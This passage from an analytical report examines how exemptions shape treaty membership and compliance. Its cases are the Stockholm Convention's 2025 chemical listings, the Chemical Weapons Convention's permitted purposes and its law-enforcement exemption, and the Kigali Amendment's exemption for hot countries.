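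One dataset on the list does separate exceptions from the other kinds of flexibility. It covers 2,090 environmental agreements and gives each a point for any of six features:

- exceptions to the main obligations
- permission to make reservations
- a withdrawal notice period of less than 12 months
- a minimum period of validity of less than five years
- permission to withdraw from part of the agreement
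- a fixed duration that the parties can renew

Scores range from 0 to 3, with an average of 0.878. The total score would be a poor measure of exemptions, since a treaty with a short notice period can score the same as one that exempts an entire industry. Researchers studying exemptions would have to use the item on exceptions separately, and even that item would group narrow exemptions with broad ones.

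In *Design Trade-Offs Under Power Asymmetry* (2021), Morin, Tremblay-Auger and Peacock, who compiled the index, studied why negotiators include flexibility when a treaty creates a conference of the parties, the regular meeting at which its members take decisions. Powerful states find it hard to convince weaker ones that they won't abuse this body, and flexibility clauses give the weaker states some protection. If this explanation is right, flexible treaties will often be those that weaker states were already nervous about. Simply comparing the membership of flexible and inflexible treaties would then understate how much the flexibility helped. It would be better to follow Kucik and Reinhardt and compare the states that can use a particular exemption with those that can't.

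### Money and membership

Assistance has by far the largest estimated effect in the study by Bernauer and colleagues, a 648% increase in ratifications, or about 7.5 times as many. This estimate can't hold for treaties in general, because a treaty with 30 members would end up with 224, more than there are states in the world. It also depends on few cases, since only 25 of the 211 treaties on Université Laval's list reserved assistance for developing countries.

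The Montreal Protocol is one of the treaties that offer financial assistance. The model predicts 145 ratifications for it, compared with 164 in the data. Without the assistance, the same model would predict about 19. Most of the difference between the two predictions probably reflects the kind of treaty that offers assistance, rather than the effect of the assistance itself. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that negotiators are most likely to include assistance when a problem requires both developed and developing countries to take part. Negotiators would presumably have worked hard to recruit developing countries to such a treaty anyway.

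Financial assistance probably does lead some countries to ratify. It was more strongly associated with ratification among the poorest 10% and 25% of countries, which are the most likely to receive it. If assistance were only a sign that a treaty is important, it should predict ratification by rich countries about as well.

The evidence on formal funds is similar. Université Laval's list includes a dataset of 178 environmental agreements that records whether each has a fund, who pays into it and who can draw on it. Between 1950 and 2011, countries were more likely to join agreements with a fund, particularly if contributions were voluntary or only some members could receive money. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund meets only the second condition, because developed countries have to contribute. These comparisons account for differences in countries' income and treaties' subjects, but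 negotiators chose which treaties would have a fund, so other differences between the treaties may partly explain the result.

Funding is a better-established predictor of membership in environmental treaties than flexibility is, partly because researchers have measured funding more directly. Bernauer and colleagues included assistance but not exemptions in their analysis, so their results don't show which predicts membership better. Their results do suggest that funding can compensate for strict rules. By their estimates, a treaty with both quantitative targets and assistance for all members would have about 25% more ratifications than a treaty with neither.

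Funding and exemptions also address different objections. A fund can pay a factory to adopt an expensive substitute, which may remove the need for an exemption. If no substitute exists, the fund can support research, but the state still has to choose between giving up the use and staying out of a strict treaty.

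## Negotiating records: exemptions in the listing of persistent pollutants

Comparisons of finished treaties leave out the bargaining, in which one state asks for an exemption and the others decide whether to grant it. This bargaining is easier to observe under the Stockholm Convention, because its parties negotiate again over every new chemical with reporters in the room. The fullest account of the 2025 talks is *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service that covers UN environmental meetings. It names states that spoke in plenary, the open session. But delegates worked out most exemptions in smaller "contact groups", where the service describes positions without naming the governments that held them. A government could therefore have threatened to block a listing without the public record showing it.

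### The route to a listing

Any party can propose a chemical for listing. The POPs Review Committee, whose experts the parties appoint, then reviews it in three stages. It first checks whether the chemical lasts a long time, travels far, builds up in living things and is toxic. It then writes a risk profile and decides whether the harm calls for global action. Finally, it evaluates possible controls and looks for alternatives to every use it can identify. The committee depends on others for this information. When UV-328, a plastics additive, reached the last stage in 2022, the Stockholm Convention Secretariat (2022) asked governments and outside observers to supply it.

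The conference of the parties meets every two years and decides whether to follow the committee's recommendation. Delegates can add exemptions that the committee rejected or never examined. Under Article 21 of the convention, they try to reach consensus, but as a last resort three-quarters of those voting can adopt a listing. A single state can therefore delay a listing but cannot be sure of stopping it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the conference has never overturned a committee recommendation. Either exemptions satisfied every state that might have blocked a listing, or few states were able to block one.

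### Staying out of a listing

After the conference lists a chemical, the UN notifies every party. A party that can't accept the listing then has one year to opt out, and most others are bound automatically when the year ends. The exceptions are states that declared, when they joined the convention, that no new listing would bind them until they ratified it. The United Nations' *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, the official record of membership, names 18 of these opt-in states among 186 parties, including China, India, Russia, Canada and Australia. India has used this freedom widely. According to Down To Earth's *Ominous exemptions*, the first eliminations it put into effect, in 2021, covered seven of the 33 chemicals in Annex A.

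An opt-out is a blunter way to accommodate a reluctant state than an exemption, because it covers every use of the chemical, has no expiry date and requires no evidence of need. If a state accepts an exemption instead of opting out, the treaty controls all its other uses of the chemical.

Some opt-outs have been temporary. The EU refused the listing of HBCDD, a flame retardant, in November 2014 and accepted it in April 2016. HBCDD's listing already had exemptions for building insulation, but the EU's own rules conflicted with the listing for a time. Japan refused the listing of PFOA, one of the fluorinated "forever chemicals", in 2020 and accepted it in 2025.

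Because a state can refuse a listing and stay in the convention, it has less reason to block one. This makes it harder to believe that a listing depended on an exemption. A state might still try to block a listing, since a ban in other countries would shrink the market for its exports.

### Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins

Medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs) are industrial chemicals that make plastics flexible and durable. Manufacturers also use them in paints, sealants, rubber and the fluids that cool and lubricate metal during cutting. The UK proposed listing them in April 2021. The UK government says the committee agreed its evaluation in October 2023 and an addendum in September 2024. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024), the final advice was to list paraffins with 14 to 17 carbon atoms and at least 45% chlorine by weight.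 The committee recommended a range of exemptions with different expiry dates.

The parties took up this advice in Geneva on 29 April 2025. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 29 April 2025* (2025), eight states, including the UK, Nigeria and Thailand, supported the listing with the committee's exemptions unchanged. India said it lacked affordable alternatives and would need exemptions. Russia questioned the basis for the listing and wanted further assessment. China and Singapore said these chemicals are hard to find in parts that pass through long supply chains. The EU agreed with the committee's conclusions but said it would propose more exemptions.

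The EU's requests came partly from its defence industry. The Council of the European Union (2025) wanted exemptions for coatings, lubricants, ammunition and ammunition packaging, with longer time limits where needed. It argued that these heavily regulated sectors needed time to identify and adopt alternatives.

In the contact group, delegates first reopened the definition of the chemicals, which the committee thought it had settled. They then discussed many new exemptions. Some wanted to allow MCCPs in PVC inside buildings, while others opposed any use in homes. The talks ran well into the second week. By then many delegations' specialists had gone home, so few of the remaining delegates understood the technical details.

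The agreed text in the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) has 13 entries for exempted uses, some of which cover several products. Entries without their own expiry date fall under the convention's usual five-year limit.

| Exempted use of MCCPs | Limit |
|---|---|
| Flexible PVC in construction, medical cables and non-food packaging film | Five years; flooring in non-commercial indoor spaces is not exempt |
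| Sealants, insulation foam, coal-mine conveyor belts, leather and several smaller uses | Five years; children's leather products are not exempt |
| Metalworking fluids for heavy-duty processes | 2036 |
| Replacement parts for vehicles, machinery, medical equipment, aerospace and defence | End of the product's life or 2041, whichever comes first |
| Ammunition devices that produce sound, smoke or light, and heat-resistant coatings for space and defence equipment | 2041, with regular reviews of need |
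| Coatings for repairing space and defence equipment | End of the equipment's life, with a review by 2041 |

The side that wanted the exemption to cover indoor PVC got most of what it asked for. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes a compromise that kept MCCPs out of flooring, wallpaper and wall panels in living spaces, but the legal text excludes only flooring. The listing also comes close to excluding some MCCPs by definition, because Annex A does not cover unintentional traces of a listed chemical, and for MCCPs a trace can be up to 3% of a mixture's weight. The parties plan to lower this limit over time.

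The committee had not considered many of the requested exemptions necessary. One delegate complained that the requests "bypassed rigorous review" and made the committee's work seem irrelevant. At the close of the conference, the EU asked parties not to make such requests again, although an observer recalled that the EU had itself requested defence exemptions.

India's request looks most like a condition for accepting the listing, but a stricter listing would not have bound India, China or Russia unless they chose to ratify it. The exemptions could still have mattered to these governments, for instance by keeping export markets open or making later ratification easier. The EU, by contrast, supported the listing from the start. Refusing its defence exemptions might have led it to opt out, but there is no sign that it would have blocked the listing. The UN sent out the amendment on 16 December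 2025, so parties have until 16 December 2026 to opt out.

### Chlorpyrifos and long-chain PFCAs

The committee had recommended listing chlorpyrifos, an insecticide linked to problems in brain development, with exemptions for certain pests on specific crops, ticks on cattle, and termites and borers in building foundations. By 29 April the draft decision contained 14 agricultural exemptions, 11 of which were not on the committee's list. The contact group tried to reduce the number. Governments that wanted an exemption explained why the alternatives didn't work for them, and others replied that countries with similar farming conditions had already banned the chemical.

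The final text covers named pests on 18 crops, including rice, wheat, maize, cotton and soya, as well as locusts and leaf-cutting ants. It omits sugar beet, which had been added on 29 April. The parties had rejected a general exemption for agriculture, but some delegates thought the draft list amounted to one.

According to Down To Earth, India was among the countries that asked for more exemptions, citing food security. The requests are evidence of demand, and the governments defended them crop by crop. But these governments wanted to keep using the chemical, and the committee had no chance to check their claims.

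Negotiations over long-chain PFCAs, a group of fluorinated chemicals that repel water and grease, were easier. The committee recommended exemptions for replacement semiconductors and for spare parts for vehicles no longer in mass production. IPEN's *POPRC 20 interventions* (2024), statements by a network of public-interest groups, objected that alternatives already existed for most known uses and that many requests for exemptions lacked a justification. The parties nevertheless agreed to essentially what the committee had proposed.

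Russia opposed this listing outright in plenary, arguing that finding a safer alternative required more research. The parties still adopted it at the same conference, without adding a Russian exemption. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin doesn't explain why Russia did not block it, but one likely reason is that, under the opt-in rule, the listing could not bind Russia without its consent. If so, the rule made a bargain over feasibility unnecessary.

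### PFHxS, a listing without exemptions

In 2022 the parties listed PFHxS, another fluorinated chemical, without exemptions. A listing therefore doesn't always need them, though PFHxS may have been easier to list this way because few governments depended on it.

A more useful comparison is with PFOA, a related chemical that the parties listed in 2019 with eight exemptions. If exemptions attract reluctant states, more of the 18 opt-in states should have ratified the PFOA listing than the PFHxS listing. United Nations records show that two had accepted each listing three years after the UN sent it out. These were South Korea and Bangladesh for PFOA, and South Korea and Slovenia for PFHxS. Japan opted out of both listings.

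Such small numbers can't rule out a modest effect. PFOA was probably also the harder chemical to give up, so its exemptions may have prevented a worse result. Many opt-in states are slow to ratify listings of any kind, so their delays may be due more to busy ministries or legislatures than to their views of the terms.

### Reopening the UV-328 listing

Switzerland proposed listing UV-328 in 2020. The parties listed it in 2023, with exemptions for some uses in motor vehicles, instruments, industrial machines, medicine and photography. They included no exemption for aircraft, because the aviation industry had assured the committee that it was already moving to alternatives.

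The industry was wrong. UV-328 turned up in sealing tapes and adhesives on nearly 4,000 aircraft destined for more than 60 countries. Each aircraft contained only 8 or 9 grams, so together they held at most about 36 kilograms, compared with world production of more than 1,000 tonnes a year.

Ethiopia asked for a new exemption on 25 October 2024, according to the trade site ChemRadar's *Ethiopia Proposes Amendment to Annex A of Stockholm Convention* (2025). The original listing was due to take effect on 26 February 2025, before the conference could consider the request, and Ethiopia opted out the day before it took effect. The United Nations' *Entry into Force of Amendments to Annex A* (2025) names the EU, Norway, Singapore, Thailand and the UK as other parties that refused the listing.

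Aircraft may not explain all six refusals. Singapore and Thailand also refused the listing of Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant, and the UK refused all three chemicals that the parties listed in 2023. Only Ethiopia, the EU and Norway singled out UV-328.

At the conference, Ethiopia proposed a five-year exemption. Switzerland replied that alternatives for these uses had already been identified and that the quantities were minimal. Colombia, Kyrgyzstan and Mexico opposed the amendment. Several other states were willing to discuss it but worried about setting a precedent. The EU supported Ethiopia provided the exemption was as short as possible. A Council decision published on EU Monitor set a maximum of five years and included military aircraft and spare parts.

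IPEN argued that the exemption was unjustified because the aerospace industry had taken part in the review from the beginning and could have tested alternatives or raised the problem earlier. Nobody had applied to keep using UV-328 under the EU's chemicals law either. But airlines might still have needed an exemption even though alternatives existed. Manufacturers could use a new tape in future aircraft, but this would do little to help a country waiting for an aircraft that already contained the old tape.

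The parties granted the exemption. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025), it covers water-sealing tape for insulation blankets and decking, as well as certain adhesives and coatings for aircraft structures and systems. It permits use but not production, and it expires by the end of 2030. Parties that use it must report each year on matters such as quantities and their progress towards ending the use. The committee will assess these reports.

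This exemption can't have made the listing possible, because the listing already existed, but it could still bring back the parties that opted out. Ethiopia, the EU and Norway meet the first conditions for a feasibility bargain, since they refused the listing and at least two of them wanted the exemption. The remaining condition is that they then accept the amended listing. According to the UN's membership record, none of the six parties that refused the listing had withdrawn their refusal by December 2025, but the amendment was not due to take effect until 9 October 2026.

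The exemption may have helped states that had accepted the listing more than those that had refused it. More than 60 countries expected to receive affected aircraft, but only a few parties opted out of the listing in time. The others could no longer opt out, so taking delivery might have put them in breach. For them, the exemption worked like the insurance in the bargaining models, except that the parties agreed to it after the problem had arisen.

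The drawback is that other industries may expect the same treatment, and a firm that expects a second chance has less reason to investigate its supply chain during the committee's review. IPEN warned that no listing would look final and that companies that had already switched to alternatives would be at a disadvantage. Giulia Carlini, an environmental lawyer, told Down To Earth that she suspected larger interests were behind Ethiopia's request.

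The parties tried to limit this damage with a companion decision, which strongly urges them not to use the amendment procedure to add exemptions once the committee and the conference have considered a chemical. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 9 May 2025* (2025), countries stressed on the closing day that this should be the first and last time they reopened a ban. But the decision only urges restraint, and the next industry to discover an overlooked use can cite the 2025 exemption as a precedent. The exemption itself is nearly harmless because the quantities are small. It could have a larger effect, which nobody has measured, on how seriously companies take the next review.

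### Which exemptions the listings needed

No government publicly made its agreement to any of the 2025 listings depend on a particular exemption. India's requests on MCCPs and chlorpyrifos are the best candidates for feasibility bargains, because India described a need and had influence over a consensus decision. The EU's defence exemptions for MCCPs are the weakest candidates, because the EU already supported the ban, though the exemptions may have been useful to the industries concerned. The long-chain PFCA exemptions are also hard to describe as concessions made to win agreement, because the one state that openly opposed the listing had not asked for them.

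The negotiations over chlorpyrifos provide some indirect evidence that exemptions matter. A few days after agreeing to ban chlorpyrifos, with exemptions, under the Stockholm Convention, governments failed to list it under the Rotterdam Convention, which requires only that countries share information and consent to imports. The Rotterdam listing was a weaker measure but had no exemptions, so its failure fits the view that exemptions made the ban acceptable. But the Rotterdam Convention also lacks an easy way to opt out of a listing, and some delegates there worried about interfering with the ban they had just agreed to. The comparison can't show which of these reasons explains the failure.

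The longer trend is no clearer. According to an IPEN count reported by Down To Earth, the parties added 18 chemicals or groups to Annex A between 2001 and 2011 but only eight between 2012 and 2022, with more exemptions in the second period. More exemptions evidently didn't produce more listings, but the convention began with chemicals that industry had mostly abandoned and has since moved on to ones still in wide use. Without exemptions, the parties might have added even fewer in the second period.

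States can also adopt exemptions they never demanded. In February 2026 the South African government told companies that they could apply for the new exemptions for MCCPs, long-chain PFCAs and UV-328. South Africa had not opted out of the UV-328 listing, and at the conference it had expressed concern about the precedent that reopening the listing would set.

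## Treaty text and ratification debates: permitted purposes in the chemical weapons ban

Negotiators fixed the Chemical Weapons Convention's main exemptions in the text that governments began signing in January 1993, whereas the Stockholm Convention's parties bargain over exemptions each time they list a chemical. Every state that joined the chemical weapons ban therefore knew which uses it could keep. The text and the debates over ratifying it are another test of whether exemptions win support. The later history of the law enforcement exemption helps test whether a permission without an expiry date weakens a ban.

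### A ban based on purpose

The convention's definitions, as published by the OPCW, define a toxic chemical as one that can kill, permanently harm or temporarily incapacitate people or animals through its action on the body. They also cover precursors, the ingredients that react at any stage of making a toxic chemical. A ban on everything in these definitions would have included hospital anaesthetics, which incapacitate patients for a few hours, along with many pesticides and much of the chemical industry's raw material.

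Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a toxic chemical is banned depends on the holder's purpose. Chemicals may be held for permitted purposes, from medicine to law enforcement, as long as their types and quantities fit those purposes. For most chemicals, though, the treaty sets no specific quantity limit.

Because the convention bans chemical weapons by purpose, it covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet. The permitted purposes made the ban broader in this respect, since governments could hardly have accepted such a wide definition without them. A ban on a list of named chemicals would have required fewer exemptions, but a state could have evaded it by developing a chemical that wasn't on the list.

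### Three schedules and a one-tonne ceiling

According to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the convention's lists, called schedules, identify the chemicals that are subject to routine checks. They do not define chemical weapons, and a chemical on no schedule is still a weapon if someone holds it for a forbidden purpose. According to NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*, one criterion for Schedule 1 is that a chemical has little or no permitted use. Schedule 2 covers other chemicals that pose a significant risk as weapons or as ingredients for them. Schedule 3 covers dangerous chemicals that industry may produce in large commercial quantities.

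The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, applies its strictest rules to Schedule 1 chemicals. A state may hold these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. The permitted purposes do not include law enforcement, ordinary industry or farming.

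A state that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must normally do so at a single small facility. It has to describe a new facility to the OPCW at least 180 days before work begins, report every year on what the facility made and why, and forecast the next year's production. Inspectors visit the site and monitor it with instruments. The treaty also allows other facilities to make up to 10 kilograms each per year. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare it.

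Even this narrow exemption has needed some flexibility for medicine. States must normally give 30 days' notice before sending a Schedule 1 chemical to another party, but they can send up to 5 milligrams of one toxin for medical or diagnostic use if they give notice by the time of the transfer.

The one-tonne ceiling limits the damage states could do by abusing the exemption. If all 193 parties held the full tonne, their combined stock would equal about 0.3% of the 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents that members declared and then destroyed (OPCW, 2025). The comparison is rough because the declared stockpiles were not limited to Schedule 1 chemicals.

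### Industry and the permitted purposes

The convention almost certainly needed some permitted purposes, since a complete ban on toxic chemicals was never realistic, but this is only weak evidence that exemptions widen membership. A draft from the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, already defined chemical weapons by purpose and banned riot control agents as a method of warfare. The draft shows what negotiators had settled on, but not which governments would have rejected a treaty with narrower exemptions.

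Ratification debates are more informative than the treaty text, because legislators have to name what they object to. In the United States, opponents emphasized the treaty's effects on companies. Spring (1996), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called the treaty a burden to business. This was a think tank's argument, so it is not evidence that chemical companies would have fought the treaty.

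The U.S. Senate's (1997) resolution approving the treaty protects industry in several ways. The president had to certify every year that the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals were not significantly harming legitimate commercial activity. This was easy to certify because, as the Arms Control Association pointed out, most of these chemicals have no relevance to ordinary commerce. Other conditions required a search warrant when a site's owner refused an inspection, and a report on the likely effects on industry before the parties added a chemical to a schedule. Another allowed the US to withhold half its contribution if an OPCW employee leaked business secrets and the breach was not remedied.

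Most of these conditions concern inspections, secrecy and future listings. The treaty already allowed companies to make and use toxic chemicals, so senators did not need to demand it. The permitted purposes may therefore have won support by preventing an argument over industrial use. This is plausible but can't be checked, because there would be no record of an argument that was avoided.

### The Senate's conditions on tear gas

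The argument over riot control agents, such as tear gas, is documented. The convention bans their use as a method of warfare but doesn't define that phrase. The US military wanted to know which uses were still allowed, and the Senate wanted the answer in writing.

Approval required two-thirds of the senators present, and the outcome was uncertain. Spring expected a vote in September 1996, but the Senate did not approve the treaty until 24 April 1997. The day before, Moore (1997) wrote in *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the treaty had looked likely to be approved until its opponents focused the debate. Shortly before the vote, Clinton (1997) announced in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* that negotiators had agreed that day on riot control agents and search warrants. Five other disputes went to the full Senate.

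The agreement on riot control agents became condition 26 of 28. It required the president to certify that the convention did not restrict American use of these agents, even against combatants, in three situations:

- peacetime military operations in a conflict to which the US is not a party, such as those in Somalia, Bosnia and Rwanda
- peacekeeping with the consent of the state concerned
- peacekeeping in which the UN Security Council has authorised force

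The condition also barred the president from changing Executive Order 11850, a 1975 order that lets US forces use riot control agents in war for some defensive purposes. The convention does not allow reservations to its articles, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* acknowledged, so the Senate instead bound the president to an interpretation of the treaty.

The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, according to Clinton. With all 100 senators voting, approval required 67 votes, so the treaty would have failed if eight supporters had voted against it. The president sent Congress the required certifications on 28 April (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 105-77*, 1997), and the convention took effect the next day.

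This comes closer to a feasibility bargain than anything in the public record of the 2025 Stockholm talks. Senators demanded a permission, they might well have rejected the treaty, and the US joined once they had the permission. But the administration accepted 28 conditions together, so we can't tell from the vote how many senators would have switched sides over tear gas alone. The concession also affected only American membership. Enough other states had already ratified the convention, with no such promise, for it to take effect without the US.

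The conditions for ratification went beyond exemptions. One required the president to certify that no sample collected in the US under the convention would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. This could weaken the treaty more than condition 26, because inspectors use independent analysis to check what a facility has been making. The same resolution declared that the convention served American interests only if every party complied strictly.

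### Law enforcement and the Moscow theatre siege

The exemption for law enforcement lets police use tear gas on rioters, even though soldiers can't use it as a method of warfare. The exemption has no expiry date and no fixed limit on quantity. States must declare which agents they hold for riot control, but not how much of each. The convention defines a riot control agent as a chemical that is not on any schedule and whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends. As a result, the routine inspections based on the schedules don't cover these agents.

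The text permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". The word "including" implies that law enforcement is wider than riot control, so the exemption might cover chemicals stronger than tear gas. In 2002 Russian security forces used an aerosolized chemical that acts on the central nervous system to end a siege in a Moscow theatre. The US State Department put the death toll at 129 hostages, according to LatestLY. Ending a siege is plainly law enforcement, so the legal question was whether the type of chemical fitted that purpose. The deaths suggest that it did not, but the treaty did not settle the question, and governments disagreed about it for years.

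The State Department also said that some countries were citing the exemption to conceal work on weapons. The *Condition 10(C) Report*, a compliance report the US produces because the Senate demanded it in 1997, named Iran and Russia as the countries of concern. These are accusations by a rival government, but an exemption based on purpose does have this weakness, because early research on a police chemical can look much like early research on a weapon.

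### The 2021 decision

Changing the rule took a long campaign. According to Dando (2020), the OPCW's Executive Council considered a draft decision in March 2020 but postponed it. Russia wanted the parties to define terms such as "law enforcement purposes" first and then amend the convention. Any party can block an amendment by voting against it, so this would have given Russia a veto. Iran (2021) objected that the draft was technically ambiguous and legally uncertain.

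The supporters chose to seek a decision on how to interpret the existing text, and such a decision did not require unanimity. The parties adopted it on 1 December 2021 by 85 votes to 10. The OPCW (2021) listed 52 co-sponsors. The 85 votes came from only 44% of the 193 parties because many states abstained or were absent.

Under the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), using these chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. The parties relied on their scientific advisers, who had concluded that the chemicals are not riot control agents and that police use of them had caused deaths and permanent harm. The decision does not address non-aerosol use or other permitted purposes, such as medicine. In it, the parties also asked the advisers to keep reviewing the science.

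Russia's envoy complained that the decision did not specify which chemicals it covered and that about 10,000 such substances have uses in farming, medicine and other fields, TASS reported. The number is irrelevant because the decision does not restrict those uses. The lack of a list creates some uncertainty, but a list would have brought back the problem that banning by purpose was meant to solve.

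According to LatestLY, the State Department said the vote had effectively ended the exemption. That is too strong, since police can still use tear gas. Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches* also notes that the ten opponents, including Russia, may not feel bound. The decision shows that parties can narrow a permanent exemption without an amendment, but it came 19 years after the theatre siege. A time limit would have forced parties to decide earlier, because supporters of the exemption would have needed to win the votes to keep it.

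### Tear gas at the front in Ukraine

A different problem arises when chemicals that police may lawfully hold turn up in war. The OPCW has reported on samples from five incidents at the front in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. It found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and soil from a trench (OPCW, 2024). Its second report, in February 2025, covered three incidents from October 2024 and also reported CS. The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025) records CS in material from an incident on 28 February 2025.

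The laboratory evidence is strong. For each report, two laboratories tested the samples independently. Ukrainian investigators had collected the samples, but for the third report the OPCW team checked the digital files, interviewed six people and concluded that the chain of custody was intact. It is harder to establish who used the gas. In its 2024 report, the OPCW did not try to identify the source, according to SpaceWar. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. Its diplomats also argued that technical assistance does not entitle the OPCW to interview witnesses or investigate, TASS reported.

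In November 2026 Ukraine sent the treaty's other parties its own investigation of a September 2024 incident. It was the first investigation to link the use of tear gas to the Russian military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The evidence included a video, posted on a pro-Russian Telegram channel, of a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. Russia's envoy called the post a fabrication, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*. The OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's methods met its technical standards, according to Fenbert (2026) in *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons*, but that confirmation does not amount to endorsing Ukraine's conclusion.

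The scale of use is less certain. Ukraine (2026) told the OPCW in March that it had recorded more than 12,500 incidents involving hazardous chemical munitions, and by November its count had reached about 14,000. These counts come from one side in the war, and the OPCW has tested samples from only five incidents. But other governments have reached similar conclusions about the practice. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), a Reuters story, cites Western intelligence findings that Russian forces used the gas to drive soldiers out of trenches and then shot at them. Officials from 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop and asked for the OPCW to identify those responsible.

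The events in Ukraine suggest that chemicals held under an exemption can be put to a forbidden use. Because police are allowed to have tear gas, a large stock of it does not prove a violation, and other states may learn of the misuse only when soldiers are exposed. These events don't test the persistence claim, which is that users will keep an exemption after a substitute exists. Neither does the continued use of tear gas by police, which the treaty was never meant to end.

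It is less clear that removing the exemption would have prevented this. A government willing to break the ban on battlefield use might also make tear gas in secret. In 2024 the US accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a gas used in the First World War, and the Kremlin denied it. If the accusation is correct, the exemption for riot control can't explain all of the prohibited use. Russia has also not claimed that the convention allows tear gas in combat. The legal distinction between policing and warfare is therefore fairly clear in this case, but it is difficult to prove who broke the ban.

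### Limits on quantity and limits on purpose

The convention's two approaches can be compared directly, because they belong to the same treaty and neither has an expiry date.

| | Schedule 1 chemicals | Riot control agents |
|---|---|---|
| Main permitted uses | Research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection | Law enforcement, including domestic riot control |
| Maximum quantity | One tonne per state | No fixed figure, but the amount must fit the purpose |
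| Declarations | Facilities, amounts and purposes, every year | The name of each agent held for riot control |
| Routine inspection | Yes, with monitoring instruments | Not under the schedules |
| What could reveal abuse | Too much material, or an undeclared chemical | Usually the forbidden use itself |

With a quantity limit, inspectors can find a violation before anyone uses the chemical, without determining what the holder intends. If the limit is based only on purpose, other states have to judge intentions, often after the harm has occurred. This is a good reason to prefer a quantity limit with inspections where practical.

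But the comparison probably overstates the effect of the ceiling itself. Schedule 1 chemicals have few civilian uses, so states gave up little by accepting a one-tonne limit. Police forces around the world use tear gas, and a large country could reasonably need far more than a small one. A strict ceiling on tear gas would have been harder to negotiate and might have reduced the treaty's membership.

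Routine inspections also cover only the facilities that governments declare. Any party can request a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, but it must first suspect that site. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a nerve agent in 2020, 45 states put formal questions to Russia under the convention. According to the *Condition 10(C) Report*, they did not get a substantive answer.

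## State choices: the Kigali Amendment's exemption for hot countries

Every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention gets the permitted purposes automatically, so membership figures can't show which states needed them. The Kigali Amendment's exemption for hot countries is more informative, because a state has to ask for it. Of the 34 states that could have used it, eight gave notice that they intended to, but all eight later decided not to.

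### Why air conditioning was the difficult case

In hot weather, a building needs more cooling, but its air conditioner has less capacity and runs less efficiently. As Seidel and colleagues explained before the 2016 deal, pressures and temperatures inside the machine also rise, which can make it unreliable. Slides from a Climate and Clean Air Coalition workshop, CCAC (2017), describe how the refrigerant and oil decompose and the motor's insulation deteriorates. Equipment sold in hot countries is usually tested at 46°C and should keep running at up to 52°C.

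Alternatives to HFCs already worked in high heat for household refrigerators, large chillers, supermarket systems and cars. The doubts were mainly about stationary air conditioners that cool air directly. These accounted for a little under a quarter of all HFC use in 2012, according to Seidel and colleagues' figures.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US tested refrigerants for rooftop air-conditioning units and found several viable replacements, according to Cooling Post's *Low GWP refrigerants win at high ambients*. A project by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, also found viable alternatives, but manufacturers would have to redesign the equipment, and the most flammable refrigerants raised safety concerns. Hot countries could therefore reasonably doubt that suitable machines would be on sale in time, even though the refrigerants existed.

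### What the 2016 deal offered

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016) describes the later schedule given to ten states: Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Each state's limits are percentages of a baseline, which is its average HFC consumption over three years plus 65% of its baseline for HCFCs, the older refrigerants that HFCs were replacing.

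| | Most Article 5 parties | The ten states |
|---|---|---|
| Years used for the HFC baseline | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Freeze at the baseline | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut, to 90% | 2029 | 2032 |
| Cut to 70% | 2035 | 2042 |
| Final limit | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

The later baseline matters as much as the later freeze. If a state's HFC consumption grew by 10% a year, it would be 46% higher in 2024–2026 than in 2020–2022, and the limits would start from that higher level. From 2028 to 2047, the later schedule also allows total consumption of about 16 times the annual baseline, compared with 13 times under the ordinary schedule. The ten states could delay the freeze by two more years if growth in certain sectors passes a threshold.

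The exemption is separate and much narrower. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2*, a state qualifies if it is on an attached list of 34 states and its average daily high exceeds 35°C in at least two months a year, averaged over ten consecutive years. Nine of the ten later-schedule states are on the list. India, the tenth, is not, probably because the test averages temperatures across a whole country. The other 25 listed states follow the ordinary schedule.

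The exemption covers only three kinds of equipment: air conditioners with several indoor units, split systems that distribute air through ducts, and ducted packaged units for commercial buildings. It does not cover the common household system with one indoor and one outdoor unit. A state must report its exempted production and consumption separately.

The exemption starts on the state's freeze date and lasts four years. To use it, the state must notify the Ozone Secretariat at least a year before the freeze, and again every four years if it wants an extension. The Protocol's expert panel, with outside specialists in high temperatures, assesses the alternatives every four years, starting four years after the freeze. It can recommend adding types of equipment to the exemption or removing them. The parties then decide whether to extend the exemption for particular types by up to four more years.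 They also promised a fast renewal process where no feasible alternative exists.

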